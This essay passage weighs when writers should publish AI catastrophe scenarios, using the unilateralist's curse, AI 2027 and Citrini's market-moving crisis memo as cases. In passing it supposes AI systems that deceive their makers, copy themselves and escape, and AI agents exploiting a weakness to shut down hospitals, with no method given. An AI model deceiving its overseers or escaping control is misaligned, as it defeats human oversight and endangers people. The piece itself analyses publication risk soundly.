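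Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. Some think it shows that the scenario failed, because a leader who had read about AI escaping human control was still worried mainly about China. They blame the authors for focusing so much on the arms race. Others point out that a vice president did not dismiss a pause outright, which they consider a great success for one piece of writing. They also find it hard to blame the scenario for Vance's concern, because Washington had been preoccupied with Chinese competition for more than a decade. But nobody knows how he would have answered if he had not read it, so the interview is weak evidence for either side.

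Shortly after the release, Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at the AI company Anthropic, posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on this in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thought the authors emphasized their forecasting skill and then told a smooth, very specific story, so readers who had not thought much about AI would see the outcome as more or less inevitable. She wanted them to point out where people could still change what happens. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

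Huang also thought the story was hard to evaluate, because readers could not easily tell which claims rested on research. The criticism that followed only partly supports this. Newman and Johnson found much to dispute, but they were criticizing the technical forecasts that the group published alongside the story, and most visitors probably did not read those forecasts.

The authors had expected to be accused of encouraging what they feared. In a footnote, they noted that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," they wrote, adding that they hoped the events would not happen. Huang knew this, but she was asking how the scenario would affect readers, and a well-meaning writer can still discourage people.

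By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect the scenario to influence events enough to become self-fulfilling. He said the group would later offer a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than relying on a few powerful people. Huang found this reasonable but suspected that Kokotajlo underrated his own influence, and she asked why the group had not waited and released everything together. The group later published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but too late to shape how the first readers understood *AI 2027*.

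Max Harms took a much more favorable view in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. He was "very glad" that AI 2027 exists and had been telling many people to read it, though he disagreed with much of it. He expected several companies to stay close together at the frontier, whereas the scenario has one clear leader, and he thought the real US government would behave less sensibly than the fictional one.

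Harms also predicted that people would later think the scenario too fast. A story built from the most plausible next steps leaves out surprises that are each unlikely, even though at least one of them will probably happen. The AI Futures Project made the same point in reply to a writer called Yitzi, who had published a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay advanced AI into the next decade. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 66 percent. Readers who do not know this may treat a missed date as proof that the authors were alarmists and take later warnings less seriously. A writer estimating V* has to account for that loss of credibility too.

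### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. Citrini wrote it with Alap Shah, an investor who had suggested the idea, and labeled it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The crisis starts because AI works well. AI agents become good enough at programming that companies begin to ask why they rent software from others, and one buyer wins a 30 percent discount by threatening to replace its supplier. Software firms lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on more AI. Their customers also cut staff and cancel the software licenses those workers used, which reduces the software firms' revenue again. Professionals who lose their jobs spend less, and other businesses respond to weak sales by replacing more workers.

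Falling demand would normally slow investment, but in the scenario it does not, because companies buy AI in place of labor. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, although its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

The trouble then spreads. AI shopping agents compare every delivery app before each order, so DoorDash loses the customers who used it out of habit. American Express suffers because agents avoid card fees and its well-paid customers are losing their jobs. Software companies default on loans that life insurers had bought with households' savings, and by June 2028 investors have begun to doubt that people with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. The scenario includes invented headlines about real companies, many credited to real outlets such as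 Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

The essay came out on Sunday, 22 February 2026. Axios reported that the social media post that launched it received 19 million views in a day. On Monday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Shares in several companies that Citrini had named fell much further. The table combines CNN's figures, as quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026), with those in *Stock Market Update*, a daily report by the financial news service Briefing.com.

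| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Yes |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes |
| Blue Owl (private credit) | 3.4% | Yes |
| Ares Management (private credit) | 7.0% | No |
| IBM | 13.1% | No |

News outlets disagreed about the cause of the selling. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the essay the primary reason. WTOP put President Trump's new tariffs first and investors' fears about AI second. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

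Individual companies had their own problems. *Stock Market Update* links IBM's fall to news that Anthropic's model Claude could help modernize programs written in the old programming language COBOL. KKR and Ares were already under pressure because Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before. The evidence for the essay's influence is stronger for American Express, because investors were reportedly worried that AI would reduce spending by high earners, one of the essay's central claims.

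The essay probably contributed to Monday's losses, but nobody has shown how much. Comparing the companies it included with those it left out does not settle the question. Citrini chose businesses that looked vulnerable to AI, so the same fears might have hurt them anyway, and investors might have applied the essay's reasoning to other companies. Investors were also nervous before the essay appeared. Lichtenberg notes that software companies had already lost about $2 trillion in value, and quotes Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times*, who thought an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall".

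Some of the losses did not last. A fund that holds software shares reached its low that Monday and had risen by more than 10 percent by 19 March (Gouws, 2026, *Technology is rain*). Investors who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. Wider harm would require a lasting fall in share prices that led people to spend less. If Goldman Sachs's estimate scales down in proportion, a lasting fall of 1 percent would reduce economic growth by only about 0.05 percentage points.

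In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion. He recalls that thousands of listeners panicked even though the broadcast included occasional reminders that it was a drama. Citrini had also put a reminder at the top of its essay, so a clear label offers at best partial protection against alarm.

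### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). It began with current data showing that unemployment was 4.28 percent, that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, and that the share of people using AI every day at work was fairly stable. Flight accepted that AI might help to improve itself but argued that businesses would not adopt it at the same accelerating pace, because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He added that replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, and that if demand made that power more expensive than human labor, companies would stop replacing people.

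Flight's main economic objection was that total output cannot keep growing while every kind of spending shrinks. When companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall or profits rise, and somebody can spend the gains. Flight argued that the economy would contract as Citrini described only if AI replaced nearly all labor, governments did nothing about it, and almost none of the profits went into new investment.

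The current data are the weaker part of the reply. Citrini had written that the damaging feedback loops had not yet begun, so healthy figures in February 2026 are compatible with a crisis in 2027. The argument about demand is more serious because it applies whatever the date, but it leaves room for a milder version of the scenario. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a reply based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person grew but wages stagnated. Many workers could suffer in the same way without the whole economy collapsing.

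The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen called Citrini's essay "incorrect right off the bat", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Daly's *The Convergence Problem* mentions that Mike Konczal put the criticisms about income distribution into formal economic models. So the essay, like *AI 2027*, quickly drew the detailed criticism that concrete claims are supposed to invite, but much of it came after the market had reacted.

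### What Citrini's authors said about publishing

Citrini's authors wrote that their sole intent was to model a scenario others had neglected, and that they hoped to prepare readers better for unlikely but severe outcomes. They thanked one person for proofreading. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, later put the chance of the scenario at 10 to 15 percent, according to *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an online summary of a Bloomberg podcast. The summary gets the essay's publication date wrong, so its figure may also be unreliable.

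Neither author seems to have expected what happened. DL News reported that Shah told Bloomberg he had expected a small reaction. Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* retells a Bloomberg interview in which van Geelen said he would not have made the essay free if he had known that shares would react. He also thought the essay had set off worries that investors already had. According to the same account, Citrini had not bet on a fall in the shares of DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all of which appear in the essay.

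Van Geelen regretted releasing the essay so widely, though he did not say he should have kept it to himself. A version for paying subscribers would have had fewer readers at first. But some of those subscribers trade shares, and any of them could have passed the argument on, so a paywall might only have delayed the reaction.

### The sign of V* and the size of the errors

Harms and Huang both read *AI 2027* closely and reached very different views of its value. Neither put a number on it, and part of Huang's complaint was about how the scenario was written. But whenever two people's estimates of V* fall on opposite sides of zero, at least one of them has the sign wrong, and that person's error is larger in magnitude than V*. The model predicts the greatest expected loss when errors are about that size. If well-informed readers can still disagree about the sign after publication, a writer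 who has seen none of the public reaction should expect to do no better.

Even if Citrini's account of AI and employment was sound, the firm misjudged how investors would respond to it. For this essay too, it remains unclear whether V* is positive or negative. The market losses may have been mostly temporary and mostly due to other causes, which would make the harm small. The value of the warning depends on whether the danger is real. Someone who agrees with Cowen will think the essay frightened people for nothing, while someone who expects a new Engels' pause may think it started a useful argument early.

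These scenarios are unusual because so many people read them. Most scenarios probably have few readers and a true value close to zero, so misjudging them does little damage. But a writer may not know beforehand which kind they have written, as Shah and van Geelen discovered.

Some of the disagreements about accuracy will be resolved in 2028, when the bets on *AI 2027* come due. By then it will also be clear whether the crisis Citrini imagined has happened. But a scenario's accuracy won't show whether publishing it did good, because an inaccurate scenario may have prompted useful precautions and an accurate one may have helped to bring about what it described. Nobody can observe how Vance would have answered without *AI 2027*, or how the market would have opened on 23 February without Citrini's essay.

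## When the model argues for restraint by scenario writers

Writers can rarely find out afterwards whether publishing did good, so they need a rule they can apply beforehand. The higher threshold is one, but it fits some situations much better than others. In the model, several people could publish the same thing, their errors are independent, and one publication settles the matter. Everyone wants to serve the common good, it makes no difference who publishes, and nobody can take a publication back. If one of these assumptions fails, the case for restraint may become weaker or stronger, depending on which one it is.

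*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern, similarly checks whether the model fits its own field. Its author notes that the conditions need to hold only approximately for the curse to arise. Nobody seems to have done the same check for scenario writing, so applying the conditions to it is mostly inference.

### Whether anyone else could publish it

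An online discussion of the curse uses the example of a button that would make every mosquito on Earth disappear. Mosquitoes spread malaria, but other animals eat them, so pressing the button might do good or harm. If a thousand thoughtful people each have such a button and no mosquitoes have disappeared, the other 999 have presumably decided against pressing theirs. Anyone tempted to press should take that evidence seriously. If only one button exists, its owner has no such evidence and can go by their own best estimate.

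A scenario writer counts toward N if they have both the idea and the means to publish it. Nearly everyone has the means, so N depends on how many people have the idea. Thousands of people could assemble a plot from the week's news. But if a story depends on the behavior of an unreleased AI model, perhaps only the few dozen employees who have seen it could write that story, and if it depends on the writer's own unpublished experiment, perhaps nobody else could.

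The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to guess at N in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it took to split them. A chain reaction could therefore produce an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

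Scenario writers draw on the same news, so the same idea often occurs to several of them at once, as apparently happened with Unicus and Citrini. A writer who thinks an idea is original should probably assume that a few others have had it too.

It is harder to tell why those others are silent. They may have rejected the idea, or nobody else may have had it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests asking how confident one can be that nobody else has had the idea, why others would have missed it, and, if they did have it, why they have not acted.

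Suppose a writer's estimate is +1, and the writer thinks it equally likely that nobody else has had the idea and that three others have, all using the threshold of 1. Publishing is worth +0.5 on average if the writer is alone, and about zero if three others considered the idea and held back. Silence is certain if the writer is alone, but three others would all stay silent only about 37 percent of the time. The silence therefore raises the chance that the writer is alone from 50 to 73 percent, which makes publishing worth about +0.36. A writer who sees no trace of a promising idea can take some encouragement, provided that anyone else who had it would have published by now. An idea that became possible only last week doesn't meet that condition, because nobody has had time to consider and reject it.

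If nobody else could publish, the curse disappears and the case for restraint weakens. The writer may still be wrong, of course.

Even if only one writer has an idea today, others may have it within a year. Staying silent then delays the idea rather than suppressing it, so V* should include only the effects of publishing it earlier. A year's delay might be valuable if someone can use it to repair a weakness, but it makes little difference if nobody will act until the idea is public.

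### Writers who make the same mistakes

People who write about AI catastrophe read each other's work, study the same charts and often know each other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

To allow for this, we can split each writer's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone:

dᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

Here c is the shared part, eᵢ is the personal part of writer i, and both follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ runs from 0, when errors are independent, to 1, when everybody makes exactly the same error. Each writer taken alone is as accurate as before. For a given c, the chance that all N writers stay silent is

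Φ((−V* − √ρ · c) / √(1 − ρ))^N

Averaging this over all values of c and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody publishes. The table shows this chance for ten writers and a scenario with V* = −1. The third column gives the number of independent writers who would produce about the same chance. The last column gives the best threshold for ten writers, with the same prior as before.

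| Correlation ρ | Chance that someone publishes | Equivalent independent writers | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 6 or 7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 4 or 5 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 between the writers' errors cuts the chance of publication from 82 to 54 percent. When the shared part of the error is unfavorable to the scenario, all ten writers tend to decide against publishing, and when it is favorable, several are willing at once. If at least one writer is willing to publish, the average number willing is 2.9, compared with 1.9 when errors are independent. A willing writer who holds back is therefore more likely to find that somebody else publishes anyway.

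Correlation also makes the others' silence less informative, which is why the best threshold falls. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, gives an extreme example. If 90 percent of a population follow one religion and all take their view of some topic from the same guru, a head count will show overwhelming support for the guru's view, even though it has measured only one opinion. Likewise, if nine writers reject a scenario because they all trust the same expert's forecast, a tenth has learned roughly what that expert thinks.

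A commenter under *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* warns that the post's analysis of the scientists' game does not hold if their errors are not independent. The threshold approach still works when errors are correlated, but it requires less restraint. Correlation also slightly raises the risk that nobody publishes a worthwhile scenario. If V* is +1, ten writers with independent errors will almost never all fail to publish, but at a correlation of 0.5 this happens about once in 200 cases.

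Writers may also share a bias, which makes them err in the same direction every time. For example, they may all be too confident that warnings lead to precautions. Correlation alone doesn't have this effect, because the shared part c is as likely to be favorable as unfavorable and so averages out over many scenarios. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a bias toward one's own ideas that affects nearly every author. The blind spot that allowed someone to come up with an idea may also keep them from seeing its flaws.

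In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call optimism of this kind "unrelated to the curse". Suppose everybody overestimates the value of scenarios by half a unit. A lone writer then publishes the V* = −1 scenario 31 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. Adjusting for N, the number of people who could publish, doesn't help because N is one. Subtracting half a unit from each estimate corrects the bias, whatever N is.

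Asking others with the same bias may even do harm. If everyone overestimates by 1.5 units, a lone writer publishes the scenario 69 percent of the time. Ten writers who averaged their otherwise independent estimates would publish it 94 percent of the time, because averaging reduces their individual errors but not the shared bias. Shared bias is a good reason for caution that a writer can easily overlook after checking that nobody else has the idea.

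### First releases and later retellings

In the model, one publication brings about the whole of V*, and further publications add nothing. The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism comes close to this. Until the late 1970s, it seems, only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the mechanism secret. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it. The staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. A second magazine printing the same thing afterward would have revealed very little.

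Most AI catastrophe scenarios, however, repeat ideas that are already public. Many writers have told the story of an AI system that deceives its makers, copies itself onto other computers and takes over. Another version may frighten or persuade some new readers, but it does not make the idea public.

If each retelling adds a little good or harm of its own, a writer's choice matters whatever the others do. There is then no special case in which that choice is decisive, and the writer doesn't need to raise the threshold for publishing because there are N writers. Suppose ten people each consider writing a version that would do one unit of harm, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. On average, 1.6 of them will publish, compared with 0.16 for a single writer. The ten make more mistakes only because they make more decisions, and the group has no extra bias towards publishing.

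The writer of a tenth version also has better evidence than the first writer had about whether to publish. The earlier writers showed by publishing that they thought it was a good idea, although they may have shared a bias or wanted attention. If their stories had caused obvious trouble, someone would probably have noticed.

A familiar takeover plot is a retelling, but if it includes a new and workable way to disable a power grid, that method is a first release and the model applies to it in full. Newness also depends on who is reading. A weakness that specialists have discussed in journals for years may be unknown to most people who would exploit it, and a lively story could bring it to their attention. So the writer should ask what the text would tell readers that they did not already know.

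One objection, from a commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that a piece of writing can't have any effect unless many people agree with it. The commenter adds that popular texts often just express what their readers already felt.

Requiring a second person's agreement reduces the danger. Suppose a scenario is published only if at least two of ten people favor it, perhaps a writer and an editor. With V* = −1 and independent errors, the chance of publication falls from 82 to 49 percent. That is still three times what it would be if only one person were making the decision. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats such cases as a generalization of the curse, in which a small minority can act against the judgment of everyone else.

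The objection would be stronger if people shared texts because they judged them good for the world, but often they share them because they are gripping or alarming. The millions who viewed the post launching Citrini's essay were not judging its V*. Readers mainly filter out dull scenarios, which would have done little harm anyway. And if a text contains a usable method of attack, one malicious reader is enough to cause harm.

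Readers can also bring the curse back in another form. When a writer posts a scenario on a small forum, any reader with a large following can promote it. Even if the writer intended it for a few hundred specialists, the most enthusiastic reader decides how far it spreads.

### Attention, income and trading positions

Everyone in the model wants to do good. Real writers may also want attention, a better job or more subscribers, and an alarming scenario can bring all of these. An investor who has bet that a company's shares will fall could also profit from publishing a story that frightens other shareholders into selling.

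Private gain has the same mathematical effect as shared optimism about the scenario. If each of ten writers has a private gain that they weigh as heavily as half a unit of public good, the chance that somebody publishes the V* = −1 scenario rises from 82 to more than 97 percent. The working paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes two ways in which self-interest leads to the wrong decision. Sometimes what is good for the person is bad for everyone else, as with the investor. At other times the person overestimates their own gain, like a writer who expects fame from a scenario and gets only complaints.

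Personal risks, by contrast, make publication less likely. People who work at AI companies may lose their jobs for publishing, and others are afraid of looking foolish. If publishing leaves each writer worse off by the equivalent of half a unit, the chance of publication falls from 82 to 50 percent.

These incentives also affect what a writer can learn from others' silence. Critch and Tsimerman thought embarrassment commonly kept people silent about extinction, and that kind of silence is poor evidence that publishing would do harm. An employee of an AI company should likewise infer little from the silence of colleagues who have signed confidentiality agreements. The writer of a financial newsletter can infer more. If several competitors had the same idea and could have profited from it, yet all held back, they probably saw something wrong with it.

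Another commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the argument for the curse assumes people are acting for the common good, and that without this assumption it doesn't follow that they act alone too often. The commenter is right about the proof. In practice, other motives could weaken or strengthen the case for restraint, depending on whether most potential publishers stand to lose or gain from publishing.

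The post's author also thinks that in fields that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. *The Progressive* is a counterexample if its staff meant what they wrote, because they published one of the world's best-kept weapons secrets for the sake of public debate. One magazine does not show that such cases are common. For AI scenarios, though, public-spirited authors are easy to find, and the danger of a new idea is often not yet widely understood.

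A selfish publisher requires a different remedy. A writer who wants to do good will hold back after learning that publishing probably does harm. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that shared goals allow people to lift the curse by reasoning or talking to each other. Someone who publishes for profit has no reason to listen, so others must change their incentives, for instance through rules against market manipulation. Writers with mixed motives can at least ask whether they would still publish anonymously and with no money at stake.

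### When it matters who publishes

In the model, a scenario has the same value, V*, whoever publishes it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that this is unrealistic, because people who judge badly or are unusually willing to take risks are more likely both to take a harmful initiative and to carry it out badly.

Suppose nine of ten writers judge well, with errors half the usual size, and the tenth judges poorly, with errors twice the usual size. For a scenario with V* = −1, the chance of wanting to publish is 2 percent for each careful writer and 31 percent for the careless one. At least one writer wants to publish about 44 percent of the time, and the careless writer is among them in 70 percent of those cases. The public is then likely to get a poor version of the scenario, with weaker research and perhaps more dangerous detail than the story needed.

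This strengthens the case for restraint. A writer about to publish what everyone else has declined to publish has evidence of being too optimistic, and some evidence of being the careless one.

Well-known writers have a further reason for care. If a famous economist retells an obscure blogger's story of financial collapse, the story reaches a new audience, so the economist can't assume that it is harmless because the blog post was. Very few other people could reach that audience, so N is small and the curse is weak, but V* may be far above or below zero.

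Some writers argue that if a careless person is going to publish the idea, it would be better for a careful version to come first. Suppose the careful version has V* = −1 and the careless one −2. If the careful version is certain to displace the careless one, publishing it is better than withholding it whenever the careless writer has more than a 50 percent chance of publishing. If it would displace the careless one only 60 percent of the time, the careless writer's chance of publishing has to exceed 83 percent, because the public could end up with both versions.

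The argument is sound when a release is imminent, but it is easy to abuse. If ten careful writers each publish because they expect one of the others to, they bring about the release that each was trying to soften. An estimate of how likely someone else is to publish should include only people who would publish regardless of what the careful writers do.

### What others can still put right

Armstrong accepts the theory of the curse and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often counteract it. Any country, and most cities, could cool the planet by releasing sulfates into the upper atmosphere, but a single city is very unlikely to do this against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries deal with comparable problems, such as pollution, through long and tedious negotiations in which they share their information and their estimates of the benefits.

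Other institutions make use of people's errors. Most entrepreneurs who back an idea that everyone else considers worthless will lose their money, but a market economy depends on some of them trying. The curse is a good reason for these entrepreneurs to think they will probably fail, but not for society to discourage them. Armstrong sees something similar in courts, politics and academic life, where people argue for their own side and the system can still reach a reasonable result.

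He names three kinds of situation in which these protections are weak:

- **Tail risks**, which are small chances of extreme harm. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work with ordinary safety reviews, which nobody had designed for the possibility of a pandemic. Because such disasters are rare, people have little data and must rely on theory. Their estimates then differ more, which makes the curse worse.
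- **Under-regulated areas.** In the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch the harm done by lead in gasoline. Armstrong concludes that its designer should have taken much more care, since nobody else was going to find the mistake.
- **New technologies**, which regulators seldom deal with in advance. Here Armstrong worries most about large companies that can give a product to a huge number of people at once. If it is popular, governments may be unable to withdraw it. Small companies have less need to worry, because regulators can usually step in later.

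Future AI, in his view, belongs to all three, but the categories fit scenario writing unevenly.

A forecast or an economic scenario enters the sort of adversarial system Armstrong describes. Critics attack it, others publish rival scenarios, and some skeptics place bets. A mistaken forecast can be useful if it leads someone to work out why it is wrong. People can also change their minds about a forecast, even though it can't be unpublished. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* also accepts that freedom to act alone can be beneficial when the harm would be minor and easy to reverse.

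Correction takes time, however. Citadel Securities answered Citrini within two days, but share prices had already fallen. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that people who disagree may get into a wasteful tug-of-war, in which they keep undoing one another's work. Writers of rival scenarios can do something similar if they spend their effort cancelling out each other's influence.

Criticizing a working method of attack does not stop it from working, and deleting the text does not remove the copies people have already made. The only real correction is to repair the weakness the method exploits, which may take years or be impossible. The writer of a scenario that describes such a method is in much the same position as the designer of leaded gasoline, because the scenario carries a tail risk and in most countries no authority will review it before release.

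Armstrong's distinction between large and small companies also applies to writers. Critics will often see a mistake on a little-read blog before a large audience does. A writer with millions of followers reaches both at once, so they have more reason to check the scenario before publishing it.

### A new attack path, an old plot and a forecast

A writer wants to build a story around a software weakness that AI agents could use to shut down a city's hospitals. Nobody seems to have described the weakness publicly, but perhaps four security researchers could also have found it. One release would be enough to make it known, and nobody could undo that. This situation is close to the one in the model. If the writer estimates the value of publishing at +1, that is just below the threshold of about 1.1 for five people. The writer might reply that the researchers' errors are probably correlated with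 their own, which lowers the threshold, possibly enough to favour publishing.

The decision is clearer when the stakes are unequal. The threshold calculation counts a unit of harm as no worse than a unit of good, and assumes that large harms are no more common than large benefits. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* includes a more general version of the scientists' game, in which a harmful paper can do more damage than the world would lose by missing a good one. If a harmful release is nine times as bad as a missed good one, even a lone writer should publish only when the chance that it does good exceeds 90 percent. An estimate of +1 corresponds to only 76 percent, so the writer should tell whoever can repair the software and leave the method out of the story, which loses little without it.

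Another writer has a takeover story in which an AI system deceives its makers and escapes, as in many earlier stories. The characters are new, and the setting is a shipping company in Rotterdam. Others have already published the idea, so the writer has no silence to treat as evidence against publishing. The story adds little to the effect of the earlier ones, and the writer can judge it without correcting for N.

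That does not prove that the story will do good. If such stories mostly make readers feel helpless, as Huang feared *AI 2027* would, each new one does a little more harm, and writers who like the genre may all fail to notice. The writer would learn more by asking a few readers how the draft affected them than by estimating how many others could have written it. A film studio that wanted to adapt the story for millions of viewers would have to consider the question again.

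Finally, an analyst takes published figures on the falling cost of AI and on employment in accounting, extends both trends, and concludes that a third of accountants will lose their jobs by 2029. Anyone with a spreadsheet could do the same, so N is large. But they will all use the same figures, so their errors will be highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, ten such analysts are about as likely to release a harmful forecast as three independent ones. The best threshold for the ten is 0.8, compared with 1.5 if their errors were independent. If this analyst says nothing, someone else will probably publish a similar forecast soon. Critics can also check the figures and extend the trends differently.

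A little-known analyst therefore needs only a moderately strong case for publishing, and should include the data so that others can find mistakes. The most likely serious mistake is one that everybody shares, such as assuming that firms will adopt AI as fast as its cost falls. An analyst whose clients trade on every note has to be more careful, because the clients may act before any critic has read it. If that analyst has also bet against the shares of accounting firms, their favorable estimate of V* deserves little trust, and someone without a stake should decide whether to release the forecast.

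## Why the same argument counts against withholding

Letting other people decide whether to release a scenario is also risky. If a writer shows a draft to several people and any one of them can stop it, the outcome depends on whoever thinks worst of it. The group will then block good scenarios too often, even if everyone means well and judges without bias. This mirror image of the curse is called the *spoiler case*.

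### The least favorable judge decides

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, would weep for him. Everything did except a giantess named Þökk, so Baldr remained in the underworld. Similarly, one missing actor can prevent a rehearsal, and one country can keep a treaty from taking effect by failing to ratify it.

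Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a country's own interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. If that argument was sincere but wrong, one country's error was enough to defeat a good resolution.

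Mathematically, this is the original problem with the sign reversed. Suppose N reviewers read a scenario and each stops it if their estimate is zero or less. One reviewer does this with probability F(−V*), so

P(someone stops it) = 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

With standard normal errors, a single reviewer stops a scenario with V* = +1 about 16 percent of the time. At least one of five reviewers stops it 58 percent of the time, and at least one of ten 82 percent. When five or ten people could publish a scenario with V* = −1, at least one of them publishes it with these same probabilities.

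Reviewers with vetoes are very good at stopping harmful scenarios, but most of that benefit comes from the first few. A scenario with V* = −1 gets past two reviewers 2.5 percent of the time and past five about once in 10,000 cases. Going from two reviewers to five prevents few additional harmful releases, but it doubles the chance of blocking a scenario with V* = +1, from 29 to 58 percent.

Reviewers, like writers, can correct for this by considering the case in which their choice decides the outcome. A veto changes the outcome only if all the other reviewers approve, so Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who could block an initiative to estimate its value on the assumption that everyone else favors it. With the same prior as before, the reviewers' thresholds are the negatives of the writers' thresholds. One of two reviewers should veto only if their estimate is below −0.54, and one of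 five only if it is below about −1.1.

If all five do this, their chance of stopping the V* = +1 scenario falls from 58 to about 9 percent, and a scenario with V* = −1 gets through about 5 percent of the time. A reviewer who thinks a scenario is slightly harmful should let it pass, because the veto would matter only if the other four reviewers had judged it more favorably.

### Pre-readers and the heckler's veto

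*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) used the spoiler case to argue against censorship. Davis had seen people cite the curse as a reason to suppress writing, and suspected that some of them were really protecting an interest group's power. An author who posts an essay against the wishes of other forum members acts unilaterally, and so does a member of a board of pre-readers who blocks an essay that the rest of the board thinks is fine.

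A heckler's veto usually means silencing a speaker by shouting or by taking loud offense, so one objection in the comments was that the phrase doesn't suit vetoes in general. Another was that pre-reading can still be a good idea, because pre-readers can vote instead of each holding a veto.

Davis suggested that LessWrong's voting system, in which readers vote posts up or down, might be an adequate check. If one user wrongly decides to publish somebody's home address, most others will recognize the mistake and vote the post down. A commenter replied that voting does not undo the harm, because people have already seen the address. The commenter still thought votes were useful for most posts, where the stakes are small and authors learn from their scores. But ordinary readers may miss a danger that an expert can see. The expert then has to explain the problem as well as vote, which can look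 much like an attempt at a heckler's veto.

Votes after release are therefore a reasonable check on a speculative forecast but a poor one on a scenario that contains a working attack method.

Another commenter observed that some vetoes don't prevent the act. When one country blocks a United Nations resolution, a group of other countries can often act anyway. Similarly, a writer whom one magazine rejects can post the scenario on a blog. If any of ten outlets could publish a scenario, the one most in favor decides whether it appears, and the original curse applies again. A reviewer can block publication only if the writer has agreed to accept a veto or if someone, such as an employer, can enforce it.

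### The bureaucrat's curse

An objection can stop a project even when the person who makes it has no formal power. William MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, described this problem in effective altruism, a movement he helped to found. Crediting Nick Beckstead, he used the name "bureaucrat's curse" for situations where everyone has a veto and the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues had already counted such situations as part of the unilateralist's curse.

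MacAskill had seen something close to this in practice. People ask for feedback on a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible, even when they should. At worst, he had seen people treat unilateralism as a reason against any competition between organizations in the movement. He thought people should be guided by the median opinion, not the most optimistic or most pessimistic one.

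In the model, a rule of stopping at one strong objection becomes more likely to block a scenario worth publishing as the number of reviewers grows. If a strong objection is an estimate below −1, a scenario with V* = +1 would draw at least one from five reviewers about 11 percent of the time, from twenty 37 percent, and from a hundred 90 percent. More than a hundred people gave feedback on *AI 2027* before its release, so this rule would probably have prevented its publication, however good it was.

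MacAskill also thinks blame makes people too cautious. Critics often attack an organization for doing its work badly but rarely attack anyone for failing to start one. A reviewer may feel the same pressure, because approving a harmful scenario could damage their reputation, while nobody will hear about a good one they stopped.

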